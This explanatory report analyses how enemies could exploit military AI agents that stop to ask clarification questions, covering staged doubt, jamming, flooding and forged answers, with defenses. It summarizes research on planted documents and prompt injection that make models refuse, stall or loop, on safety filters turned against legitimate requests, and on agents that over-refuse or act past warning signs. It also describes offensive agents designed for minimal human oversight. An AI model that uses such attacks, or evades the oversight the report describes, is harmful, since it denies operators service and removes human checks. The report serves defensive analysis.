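# How an enemy could exploit military AI agents that stop to ask for clarification, and how to defend them

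## How a military AI agent asks, waits and escalates

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software or machines, whereas an ordinary chatbot only returns text. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write everyday language. *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, Freestone's study for the Australian Army, describes how a person usually types a request in plain words and the model turns it into something a machine can execute, such as program code, an email or a series of steps on a website. Speed is a large part of agents' appeal to armed forces, but it is also part of the worry. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point argue that agents' abilities have grown faster than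 the means of directing and checking them, a gap they call the control deficit.

Everyday language leaves a lot for the listener to fill in, and an agent can fill it in wrongly. Soldiers have the same trouble with each other, and Freestone lists the habits armies have developed to prevent it, among them standard vocabulary, fixed formats for orders, and readback, in which the receiver repeats an order so that the sender can catch a mistake. A clarification request does a similar job. It is a question the agent sends to a person when an order has more than one possible reading, and it gives that person a chance to step in before the agent acts. But the agent then depends on exchanging messages during a war, and the enemy has good reason to interfere with them.

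### The convoy example

In a hypothetical brigade of a few thousand soldiers, an AI agent directs supply convoys and unarmed drones. It sends drivers their routes and departure times, and sends drones to look at roads and crossings. One duty officer answers its questions, on top of other work. The commander has ordered the agent to "move the convoys once the bridge is secure".

"Secure" could mean that friendly troops hold both banks, that engineers have checked the bridge for explosives, or that nobody has fired on it for some hours. "The convoys" could be every convoy in the brigade or only the ones already loaded. A human officer who sat through the morning briefing would probably know what both terms meant. The agent has the text of the order, the convoy schedule, the drone pictures and any reports from units near the river.

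The agent in this example has no weapons and never chooses a target. Its mistakes can still lead to wasted fuel, lost trucks and dead drivers, and a brigade can run out of ammunition because its trucks sat on the wrong side of a river.

### The loop in five steps

1. The order arrives. The agent compares it with the schedule, the pictures and the reports.
2. The agent finds more than one reading. Friendly troops hold both banks, say, but the engineers have not reported. On one reading the convoys should leave now, and on another they should wait. If every reading led to the same action, the agent would have no reason to ask.
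3. The agent sends a question. It goes by radio to the duty officer, ideally with the possible readings, the action that would follow from each, and the latest time at which an answer would still be useful.
4. A person answers. The duty officer picks a reading or, if the choice is above a duty officer's authority, passes it to the brigade commander. Passing a decision up to someone with the authority to make it is escalation, and the links, software and people that carry questions up and answers back are the escalation channel.
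5. The agent acts on the answer or follows its fallback rule, which sets what it does when no trusted answer arrives in time. The rule might be to hold every convoy in place, or to send only the one with medical supplies. Somebody has to write this rule before the operation, without knowing why the answer will be missing.

In the second step, the agent judges which doubts are worth asking about. In a simple version, asking is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the agent's best reading is wrong, L is the loss if it acts on a wrong reading, and C is the loss from asking, which is mostly delay. Suppose that driving onto an unchecked bridge would set the brigade's supply back by 40 hours, and that the duty officer normally answers within half an hour. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 1 in 80, so a sensible agent would ask quite often.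 If an answer took ten hours, asking would be worthwhile only above 1 in 4.

But the agent has to decide whether to ask before it knows how long the answer will take. If an enemy then delays the answer, a sound decision to ask can become a bad one. The rule also assumes that the answer will be right, which is not a safe assumption when an enemy is working against the brigade.

### Four points an enemy can attack

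Security engineers classify attacks by which property the defender loses. Availability means a system works when its users need it. Integrity means nobody has altered information without permission. Authenticity means a message comes from the sender it names.

| Point of attack | What happens in the convoy example | Property the attack hits |
|---|---|---|
| The doubt | The enemy stages activity near the bridge, the agent can no longer tell whether the bridge is secure, and the convoys stop | Availability, by way of the integrity of what the agent observes |
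| The link | The enemy jams the radio, and the question or the answer never arrives | Availability |
| The people | The enemy causes so many questions that the duty officer falls behind or approves them unread | Availability at first, then the integrity of the decisions |
| The answer | The enemy sends a false "yes, go", or changes a real "no" into a "yes" | Authenticity if the enemy invents the answer, integrity if it alters one |

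An enemy can create doubt on purpose so that the agent stops or asks, which is called induced ambiguity. It can also attack the people the agent asks, which is called flooding. Both attacks exploit the agent's caution, so they stop a more cautious agent more easily.

The people who answer an agent's questions are probably a weak point even without an enemy. According to Defense News' *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026), Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, said that an agent could finish in two days work that had taken an analytics support officer six months. He was describing one kind of desk work, and convoy operations are limited by how fast the trucks can move. But if an agent handles decisions at anything like that rate, and even a small share of them raise a question, one duty officer will not keep up.

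The attacks also differ in how easily the brigade would notice them. The staff can easily see that a convoy has stopped, although they may not realize that the enemy caused the stop. After a false answer, everything looks normal because the agent has received a reply to its question and the trucks are moving. This makes a single attack on the answer more dangerous than a single attack of the other three kinds, but it also demands the most of the attacker.

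### Three kinds of enemy

What an enemy can do to the loop depends on what it can reach.

An observation-only enemy can affect only what the agent sees and reads. It can park vehicles near the bridge, or spread false reports of mines where the agent will pick them up. It can also use prompt injection, which means planting text with instructions that the language model may follow as if its user had given them. This enemy needs no radio and no access to the brigade's equipment. It can directly manipulate the agent's doubt, and by creating many doubts at once it can also flood the duty officer with questions.

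A link enemy can do all of that and can also jam the radio link or transmit on it. Jamming blocks questions and answers. Transmitting lets the enemy try spoofing, which means sending a message while posing as someone else, and replay, which means resending a genuine old message. Whether either one works depends on authentication, the check that a message came from its claimed sender and that nobody altered it on the way. A brigade in a major war should expect this kind of enemy. Harper (2026), in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*, reported that Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told his forces to assume that they will be "jammed across the spectrum".

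A key-holding enemy has also captured secret keys or equipment, such as a working radio from an abandoned truck. Its messages may pass every check because the keys are genuine. Until somebody notices the loss and cancels the keys, authentication is of little use, and the brigade's main protection is a limit on how much any one answer can change.

### What militaries had, and wanted, in late 2026

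The convoy agent is invented, but parts of it exist. The closest match in logistics comes from US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that during the Iran war of 2026 the command's technical staff sat beside the operators and built about 33 applications in two weeks. One tool read incoming State Department cables and picked out those that mattered for the command's work, such as restrictions on bases and overflight. After the team gave it data on aircraft and cargo movements, it could summarize the past 24 hours, including late arrivals, in about 15 seconds, which had taken four or five people hours. The tool reads and summarizes for a commander, who then decides, while the convoy agent also gives the drivers their instructions.

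The drone half of the example is closer to a sales pitch. In *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, Terrill (2026) reports that the head of the startup Rivet imagines a soldier commanding an AI agent that in turn commands robots and drones. Freestone notes that soldiers in Ukraine were already typing questions in ordinary language into a battlefield app from the company Palantir. This is the reverse of the loop above, in which the agent asks the person.

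Agents have gone furthest in computer networks. In April 2026, US Army Cyber Command set up a group called Task Force Lexington to build agents for specific jobs, such as network analyst. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that the agents train in an isolated test environment, people check their work and retrain them, and the command then lets them into the Army's part of the Defense Department network. Eubank said that so far none had strayed and that the command means to reduce the guardrails gradually. According to Defense News, a board within the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, and in October all of the work still had a human in the loop, with daily check-ins. In both reports people start the checks, and neither mentions agents asking questions themselves.

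The Army's Project Griffin, a pilot program for agents that read the Army's network sensors and respond to intruders automatically, has something closer to an escalation rule. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) summarizes the Army's request to industry, which calls for "confidence thresholds" that administrators can set by hand to govern the level of response. This is similar to the p × L rule, with people choosing the cutoff in advance. The request also calls for a record of every action, a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and an "undo" function. Undo is better suited to network actions, such as blocking a connection, than to physical ones, such as moving a convoy across a river. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Army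 chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology in October to support the project.

*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reported on a very different design the same month, drawing on Army Cyber Command documents about a program code-named ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents would move through an adversary's computer systems and "neutralize" targets there, and the documents describe the program as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the program's public web page, which states that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". Companies submitted 65 proposals, and the organizers picked one on October 8. Slides from a June event showed a prototype planned for about November 23.

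ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would have little chance to ask questions. They are to report back as little as possible and hide the transmissions they cannot avoid, according to the summary of Biddle's article in Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026). The Army would program in some "predefined triggers" for what to attack and where. Asking a question requires a transmission, which can reveal a hidden agent. Removing the questions eliminates three of the four points of attack, since an enemy has no exchange to jam, no officer to flood with questions and no answer to forge. It also removes the person who might have caught a misreading, and an enemy can still mislead the agent just as easily by shaping what it observes. Eubank's remarks about humans in the loop are consistent with this, because they concerned the command's work at that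 time, when ECHOTRIBBLE was still only a plan.

More such programs are likely. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* that the Army awarded $93.6 million to nine companies for applications in its new command-and-control software. Vincent (2026) reported on December 2, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that an internal Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Freestone, however, would keep agents to low-stakes work such as summarizing and translating, and recommends against using them for any task that needs a high level of trust or autonomous decisions, which would include the convoy agent's task.

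None of this reporting describes an enemy attacking a military agent's questions or the answers to them. The closest is a concern raised by Wayne Sok, a product manager in the Army's defensive cyber arm, who told industry that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed", according to Lawrence's article on Project Griffin. Sok was speaking of agents in general. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that agents are safe from such attacks. A unit that lost a convoy this way might never learn the cause, and would be unlikely to publish it if it did. Agents that work on home networks under daily supervision have also given enemies few such questions to attack. For now, evidence of how these attacks would work has to come from civilian tests of AI systems, radio warfare and security engineering.

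## Creating doubt to make the agent stop

An enemy can stop the convoys without interfering with the brigade's radios by manipulating what the agent sees. Armies have long done this to each other's officers. *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on military deception, lists an enemy's "inactions" among the results a deception can aim for. Planners who follow it ask whether the target will see the staged event, whether it will believe it, and what it will then do or fail to do. Getting the target to believe the event is usually the hard part. This is easier with an agent that asks when it is unsure, because the enemy only has to make the agent think the bridge is likely enough to be mined to justify a question.

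### Where the doubt comes from

The convoy agent can be unsure what its order means, whether the facts meet the order's conditions, or which of two conflicting orders to obey.

An order's meaning is open to doubt before the enemy does anything. Freestone compares everyday language with programming languages, in which each symbol has one meaning and the programmer must spell out everything the machine needs. English speakers use the same words for different things and rely on the listener to work out the rest from the situation, the earlier conversation and a shared culture. From the 1960s on, many programmers hoped to make programming languages that read like ordinary English. That project failed, and Freestone finds that people most often blame ambiguity, followed by dependence on context. Standard vocabulary and fixed order formats make military English a little more like a programming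 language, but soldiers still use their common training to fill the gaps. To close every gap, the commander would have to foresee every situation in which the order might apply and write a rule for each, which amounts to writing a program and takes more time than anyone has during a battle.

The history of programming is weaker evidence about language models, which handle context far better than the software of the 1960s did. A better model will more often guess correctly what a commander meant by "secure". But if the commander never considered whether an area under occasional shelling counts as secure, there is no intended meaning for the model to guess.

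The enemy can make an order's ambiguity matter without changing the order. Every reading of "secure" leads to the same action while friendly troops hold both banks, the engineers have found no explosives, and nobody has fired since yesterday. After one mortar round lands near the bridge, different readings lead to different actions.

Doubt about the facts can arise even when everyone agrees on the meaning. Freshly dug earth on the approach road may look like a minefield in a drone picture. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal study of countermeasures against military AI, Kwik (2024) notes that an enemy can mislead such a system just by changing its surroundings, without access to the system. The changes that work best may look trivial to a person. In Kwik's illustration, an image-recognition model works in a heavy snowstorm but fails because of a bumper sticker. A duty officer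 might therefore look at the same picture as the agent and not understand why the convoy stopped.

An enemy can also easily provoke conflicts between orders. Suppose a standing order forbids convoys from moving while enemy drones are overhead, and today's order requires a convoy to deliver ammunition before dark. The enemy can make these two genuine orders conflict by flying one cheap drone along the road in the afternoon.

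### How little doubt is enough

The basic rule is that the agent should ask when p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance of a wrong reading, L is the loss from it, and C is the loss from asking. To make the agent stop, the enemy has to create enough doubt to raise p × L above C.

Suppose a convoy of ten trucks would lose 100 truck-hours if the agent acted on a wrong reading, while stopping to ask would delay every truck by half an hour, for a loss of 5 truck-hours. The agent then asks whenever p, its estimated probability that the reading is wrong, is above 0.05. If p is 0.03, driving on has an expected loss of 3 truck-hours, so the convoy continues. If the enemy raises p to 0.06, the expected loss becomes 6 truck-hours and the convoy stops, although the agent still considers its reading 94% likely to be right.

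An enemy that does this twelve times in a day takes 60 truck-hours, or six hours from every truck. If each halt takes a drone operator ten minutes, the enemy has spent two hours. The net damage is smaller than 60 truck-hours, because halting also prevents some losses. If the drone flights were only a bluff, the true chance of error stayed at 0.03, and driving on every time would have lost an average of 3 truck-hours per decision through occasional disasters. Each halt uses 5 truck-hours and avoids that average loss of 3, so the enemy's net gain is 2 per halt, or 24 for the day. That is still a good return on two hours of flying, as long as the drone isn't shot down. The enemy can gain much more by choosing when to force a halt, since a half-hour delay that may do no harm at noon may hold the convoy until morning if it comes at dusk.

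*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form of the rule. The agent lists the possible answers to a question, works out the best action after each one, and averages the values of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then subtracts the value of acting at once. The difference is the value of the question, and the agent asks only if that value outweighs the drawbacks of asking. The p × L rule is the special case in which the answer is certain to settle the matter. Both forms need changing if an answer might be forged. Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

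Those tests did not include an adversary, and the method is vulnerable to one. The language model estimates the probabilities from text it has read, so an enemy that supplies some of that text can influence p.

### Whether agents ask, and about what

Language models do not follow the rule closely. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of office-type tasks in simulated software. The agent should do the task in one version of each pair, but a single change in the other, such as a missing detail or two records that disagree, means that it should refuse or ask. Agents behaved correctly in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted and in 59.1% of those where they should have held back. When they should have held back, the models did so in 63% of responses if the task would change something and in 62% if it only called for a report, where the stakes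 are lower. L therefore seems to have had little influence on them.

The models did worst on conflicting evidence, the category closest to the doubt about the bridge. They got both halves of a pair right only 28% of the time. In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen the warning sign. *AgentAbstain* suggests that a staged contradiction would often fail to stop an agent built on one of these models. This does not make the brigade much safer, because the same agent would also drive past a real warning.

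How often an agent asks depends heavily on the model. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on simulated company work with missing details, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the task and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. A convoy agent that asked this late would already have trucks on the road.

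In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask about the right things. They took 300 database and software tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary pieces of information in each. The agent could ask a simulated person, who supplied a piece of information only if the agent asked about it.

| Model | Gaps asked about, database tasks | Questions on target, database tasks | Gaps asked about, software tasks | Questions on target, software tasks |
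|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information. When it had to find the gaps itself, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four. Another experiment by Trinh and colleagues is more relevant to induced ambiguity. When the same model could read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Most of its useful doubts came from what it found while working, and in a war the enemy can tamper with much of what an agent finds.

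Newer models still ask about the wrong things. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks that simulated users described in their own words. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not improve its task completion on the users' requests, which went from 0.434 to 0.421. On action tasks with complete instructions, where no question was needed, completion fell from 0.583 to 0.472 because the simulated user's answers added conditions that were not in the original task.

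*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal is unclear, but would do little to stop agents from breaking constraints. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models often recognize ambiguous questions when told to judge them, but rarely ask for clarification in practice. Adding background text made them ask even less.

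None of these tests involved an adversary. Researchers created the gaps to see whether the agent would notice them, and the work was civilian. For the brigade, the main lesson is probably that today's agents ask too few questions and target them poorly. But developers are working on this, and a successful fix would make agents easier for an enemy to stop. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model to ask better questions, with some success. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models correctly held back more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively.

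### Planted content that makes a model stall

Research with a real adversary is a separate line of work, and most of it studies models that refuse to answer or run for too long, not agents that ask for clarification. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) give the clearest example in *Machine Against the RAG*. They attacked systems that retrieve documents from a database and pass them to a language model to write an answer. They added a single document, which the system retrieved for the intended question more than 97% of the time. That document could make the model decline to answer, supposedly because it lacked information or because an answer would be unsafe, even though the other retrieved documents still contained the answer. The attack required no hidden instruction and no knowledge of which model the system used.

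Models with higher safety scores tended to be more vulnerable, since the attack exploits their readiness to refuse. This is the best evidence that caution can be a target, but it applies only partly to a military agent. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the attacker could query the system repeatedly while refining the document, which an enemy could hardly do with a brigade's agent. The attacker also had to know the exact wording of the question, though standard order formats would make it easier to guess.

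Planted content can also waste an agent's time without making it refuse. In *LoopTrap* (2026), text that the attacker prepared in advance makes an agent judge a finished task unfinished and keep working. *OTora* (2026) slows an agent's reasoning but leaves the outcome correct, so nothing looks wrong. *OTora* mostly assumes an attacker with full access to the model's internals, which is realistic if the brigade uses a model that anyone can download, but much less so otherwise. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) makes a safety filter block legitimate requests. This attack works through the client software and its configuration files, so a user can remove the threat by inspecting them, and an enemy that can only park vehicles near a bridge is unlikely to manage it.

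Researchers working on image and data classifiers described the general idea earlier. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) defines an "underconfidence attack", which raises a model's measured uncertainty until people or other software disregard its output. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a hospital that has to do unnecessary further analysis because its system has become unsure. The doctors there are in much the same position as the duty officer in the convoy problem.

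Models can stall without any attacker. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), safety training teaches models to associate harmless phrases with refusal when those phrases appear in harmful examples, and the models then reject innocent requests with similar wording. Front-line reports often mention mines, explosives and casualties, so a model with ordinary civilian safety training might refuse to process some of them. An enemy that discovered which reports trigger refusals could supply more of them.

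None of these attacks aimed to make an agent send a person a needless question. It is reasonable to infer that such an attack would work, because studies have separately found that agents form their doubts from what they encounter and that planted content can make models stop. How often it would work against a current agent is unknown.

### Which defenses help

The simplest defense is for the agent to ask only when the answer would change its next action. Many questions in the tests by Trinh and Li and their colleagues were unhelpful, so a strict filter should save time even in peacetime. It also wastes some of the enemy's effort, because the agent won't stop to ask about activity staged beside a road that no convoy will use. But an enemy that has watched the brigade cross the same bridge for a week can create doubt about that bridge, and the agent would still stop to ask.

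The agent can also carry on with the parts of the task that aren't in doubt. Whatever the state of the bridge, the trucks have to reach the river, so the agent can send them to a wood a few kilometers short of it and ask while they drive. If this cuts C, the time lost per question, from 5 truck-hours to 1, twelve staged alarms waste 12 truck-hours instead of 60. But a lower C also lowers the threshold for asking, here from 0.05 to 0.01, so the agent asks more often and the duty officer gets more messages, unless C also counts the officer's time. The early steps also have to be reversible. In one of the *AgentAbstain* tasks, seven models canceled a traveler's flight before they detected that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. The ten trucks would also be at some risk while parked in a wood near the front.

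Defining terms in advance removes much of the doubt about meaning. The brigade could define a bridge as secure when friendly troops hold both banks, engineers have checked it, and nobody has fired on it for two hours. The agent may still doubt whether those conditions are met, and a fixed definition can make the enemy's job simpler. If the definition leaks, or the enemy works it out from the convoys' behavior, the enemy can keep the bridge from counting as secure by shelling it at least once every two hours. A definition that leaves room for judgment, such as "secure when the engineer officer at the bridge declares it open", is harder to exploit. But the agent then depends on a message from that officer, which the enemy can try to block or forge.

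A run of similar doubts may be a sign that an enemy is creating them. If the agent normally has one doubt a day about a bridge, and such doubts arise independently, four or more in one day would happen by chance about one day in fifty, which is rare enough to justify an alert. But real doubts are not independent. A genuine attack on the bridge would produce shelling, smoke and worried reports all at once. The alert should therefore bring in a person and a second source, such as a drone looking from another angle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise separate detecting a deception from confirming it, and advise staff to study how the enemy has used deception in the past. A log of every question and what prompted it would help them do that. The agent should not start ignoring the doubts on its own, because an enemy could then stage four false alarms so that the agent disregards the fifth, which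 is real.

Raising the threshold has the same flaw. Suppose the brigade, tired of halts, tells the agent to ask only when p is above 0.20. The enemy now needs a much more convincing deception to stop the convoy. But the agent also drives on when p is 0.15, accepting an expected loss of 15 truck-hours to save 5. An enemy that wants the trucks on a mined bridge previously had to keep p below 0.05, and now it can leave clues that raise p almost to 0.20. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* calls this an "overconfidence attack", the reverse of the underconfidence attack. The models in *AgentAbstain* already acted too readily, so a higher threshold would make the problem worse in many of them. A quick second look at the bridge is better, because it brings p closer to the truth whichever way the enemy is trying to move it.

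### Ruses, perfidy and protected emblems

Most ways of creating doubt are lawful. Article 37(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, permits ruses of war and lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Kwik concludes that countermeasures against AI generally count as ruses. Dummy mines, a drone flown to cause alarm and a false report of shelling would normally qualify.

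Article 37(1), by contrast, forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting the belief that the law of war protects someone, and then betraying that belief. If a soldier lies by the road pretending to be wounded, the convoy stops, and the soldier's comrades shoot the drivers, that is perfidy. If the convoy only loses half an hour, Article 37(1) does not cover the trick, because nobody has been killed, injured or captured. Article 38, which has no such condition, forbids improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and similar emblems, and deliberate misuse of the flag of truce. Painting a red cross on an army truck and parking it on the bridge is therefore unlawful even if it only causes a delay.

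The drafters had human victims of deception in mind, and lawyers could dispute whether software can hold a belief that someone could betray. That may not matter much in the convoy case, because the agent sends its question to a duty officer, who can be deceived.

An enemy willing to break these rules could stop a careful agent by feigning protected status. The loss from forcing a real ambulance off a bridge is very large, so the agent might set L at 1,000 instead of 100. With C still at 5, it would then ask as soon as p reaches 0.005, and almost any vehicle with a red cross would stop the convoy. The brigade cannot fix this by teaching the agent to discount the emblem, because real ambulances carry it too. Kwik notes that an enemy's countermeasures do not reduce a side's own duties to take precautions and to distinguish civilians from fighters. The brigade can have a person check each case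 quickly and keep the pictures as evidence of misuse, but it will have to accept some of these halts.

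## Jamming the link, and what the agent does when no answer comes

The best remedy for many staged doubts is a quick check by a person, which needs a working link between the agent and the duty officer. An enemy with a radio can wait until the agent has a question and then jam the link, without having to create the doubt itself.

### How jamming works

A radio receiver picks up everything on its channel, and it can recover a message only if the wanted signal is strong enough compared with the rest. A jammer adds noise until the signal is too weak by comparison. The outcome depends on J/S, the ratio of jamming power to signal power at the receiver. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Electronic and Information Warfare* defines a radio's jamming margin as the highest J/S it can tolerate.

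Both powers fall with distance. In open space, and with similar antennas,

J/S = (jammer's power ÷ sender's power) × (sender's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

If the duty officer's transmitter is 20 km from the lead truck and a jammer transmitting at the same power is 10 km from the truck, the jamming arrives four times as strong as the officer's answer. Near the ground, power usually falls off faster with distance than this example assumes, which increases the closer jammer's advantage.

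Because the ratio is measured at the receiver, a jammer near the trucks may block the answers but not the questions. The duty officer's radio, much farther back, still picks up the agent clearly. The officer reads the question, replies, and goes on to other work, believing the matter is settled, while the convoy waits.

Radios can raise their margin by spreading a message over a much wider band than it needs, for example by hopping between frequencies in an order that only the two ends know. An enemy who doesn't know the order has to spread its jamming power across the whole band. The advantage is roughly the width of the band divided by the data rate. In an example from *Electronic and Information Warfare*, a signal of 100 bits per second spread over 10 million hertz gains a factor of 100,000, minus some losses. A video feed of a million bits per second would gain only a factor of 10 over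 the same band, so the agent's question is much easier to protect than the pictures from its drones.

But a slow message spends longer on the air. At 100 bits per second, a 300-character question takes 24 seconds to send, and according to the chapter, even a second or so of transmission can give away the sender's position. Frequency hopping does little to hide it. The brigade can shorten its messages by agreeing on codes in advance. An officer choosing among four listed readings needs only two bits to send the choice, plus more to prove that the answer is genuine.

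Jamming has drawbacks for the enemy too, because it ties up equipment and makes the jammer a target. The chapter recommends it mainly for disrupting a link briefly, which may be all that an enemy of the convoy needs.

### Why delay can be as useful as silence

Let s be the chance that a single message gets through. The question and the answer must both get through, so one exchange succeeds with chance s². If the agent restarts the exchange after every failure, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − s²)^n.

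| Chance that one message gets through (s) | One try succeeds | At least one of three tries succeeds | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 99.3% | 2 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 86.7% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 57.8% | 11 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 24.6% | 32 |

At s = 0.3, almost a third of messages still arrive. But if each try takes ten minutes, the agent needs more than five hours for a 95% chance of an answer, compared with 20 minutes at s = 0.9. The average wait rises from about 12 minutes to almost two hours. With ten trucks waiting, the average delay per question rises from 2 truck-hours to more than 18.

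If the answer is only useful for half an hour, the agent gets three tries, and an enemy that holds s at 0.3 for that half hour keeps the answer from arriving in time about three times in four. Partial jamming may even suit the enemy better than a complete block, because the staff would probably investigate a dead radio, whereas patchy reception is normal in hills.

Delay can also make a correct answer wrong. If the duty officer approves the crossing at noon and the message gets through at three, the answer is genuine, but the bridge may have changed since. An expiry time in the message guards against this.

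Restarting the exchange wastes any question that got through, so it is better to repeat each message. If the agent sends its question three times and the officer sends the answer three times, each leg has a 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, chance of success. The whole exchange then has a 43% chance, up from 24.6%, still using at most six messages.

All these figures depend on each message succeeding or failing independently. That fits bad reception better than jamming, since a jammer may stay on for forty minutes and block every try. Against such a jammer, relaying the message through a drone or driving to the far side of a hill helps more than repeating it. Constant repetition can even help the attacker. *Electronic and Information Warfare* cites a summary of Soviet doctrine in which the attacker destroys a third of its opponent's communications, denies it the use of another third, and lets it clog the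 last third with its own traffic. A dozen agents repeating unanswered questions would add to that traffic.

### The two generals problem

Some answers require both sides to act together. Suppose the duty officer wants the convoy to cross at 14:00 and has asked the artillery to lay smoke then. If the convoy doesn't come, the smoke will still show the enemy where it planned to cross, and if it crosses without smoke, it will be exposed. The officer sends the time but can't tell whether it arrived, so the agent sends an acknowledgement. The agent can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, so the officer confirms receiving it, and so on.

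Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, after two armies that must attack a city at the same time and can communicate only through messengers the defenders may capture. No number of acknowledgements can guarantee that they attack together. Suppose some exchange of messages did guarantee it, even when messages go missing, and take the shortest such exchange. It must contain at least one message, because the armies can't agree on a time without communicating. Whoever sends the last message can't tell whether it arrived, and so must attack either way. The receiver must then also attack either way, or the sender would sometimes attack alone. The last message was therefore unnecessary and a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption.

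In practice, repetition makes failure unlikely. If the officer sends ten copies at s = 0.3, the chance that none arrives is only 2.8%, again assuming independent losses. The problem matters more for planning, because a good plan has to work even if one side acts alone. For example, the artillery could fire when an observer sees the first truck move, so nobody has to confirm a time.

Most of the convoy agent's questions are easier than this. When it asks whether the bridge is open, the agent needs the answer, but the officer doesn't need to know that the answer arrived. A brigade that expects jamming should try to limit its agents' questions to that kind.

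### What drones do when they lose their link

For decades, drone makers have written fallback rules for when a drone loses contact with its operator. Large military surveillance drones typically follow a route the crew loaded in advance, circling at a set point while they try to reconnect and flying home if that fails. Commercial drones usually hover, land or return to their take-off point, depending on the owner's settings. Small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through live video, often just cut their motors and fall. Some newer ones continue toward a target the pilot has already marked.

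Such rules can fail even without enemy interference. In August 2010 a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link and did not follow its return procedure. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software problem.

An enemy may also be able to exploit a rule that works as intended. In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that his side had jammed the drone's link to force it onto autopilot, then fed it false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran as if at its own base. American officials said the drone had malfunctioned, and the engineer's account remains unproven. If it is true, the Iranians jammed the link to put the drone into a mode they could predict.

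### What jamming did in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has provided far more evidence about jammed drones than any earlier conflict. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. They also reported that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front. In February 2025 they reported that between 60 and 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, though jamming was only one of the causes. Both armies have changed their equipment since.

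One response was to make drones less dependent on their pilots. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The figures don't come from a controlled trial, and units may well have given the better drones to better pilots. A difference that large still explains why armies want the technology.

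The other response was to replace the radio. Since 2024 both sides have flown FPV drones that unwind a thin optical fiber behind them, often over 10 to 20 km. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fiber, and the drone emits no radio signal that could give it away. But the drone has to carry a heavy spool, the fiber can snag or break, and a line lying across a field may lead the enemy back to the pilot. *Electronic and Information Warfare* lists dedicated lines and optical fibers among the best protections where they are feasible, and mentions that the telephone network in Stalingrad kept working for both armies throughout the siege.

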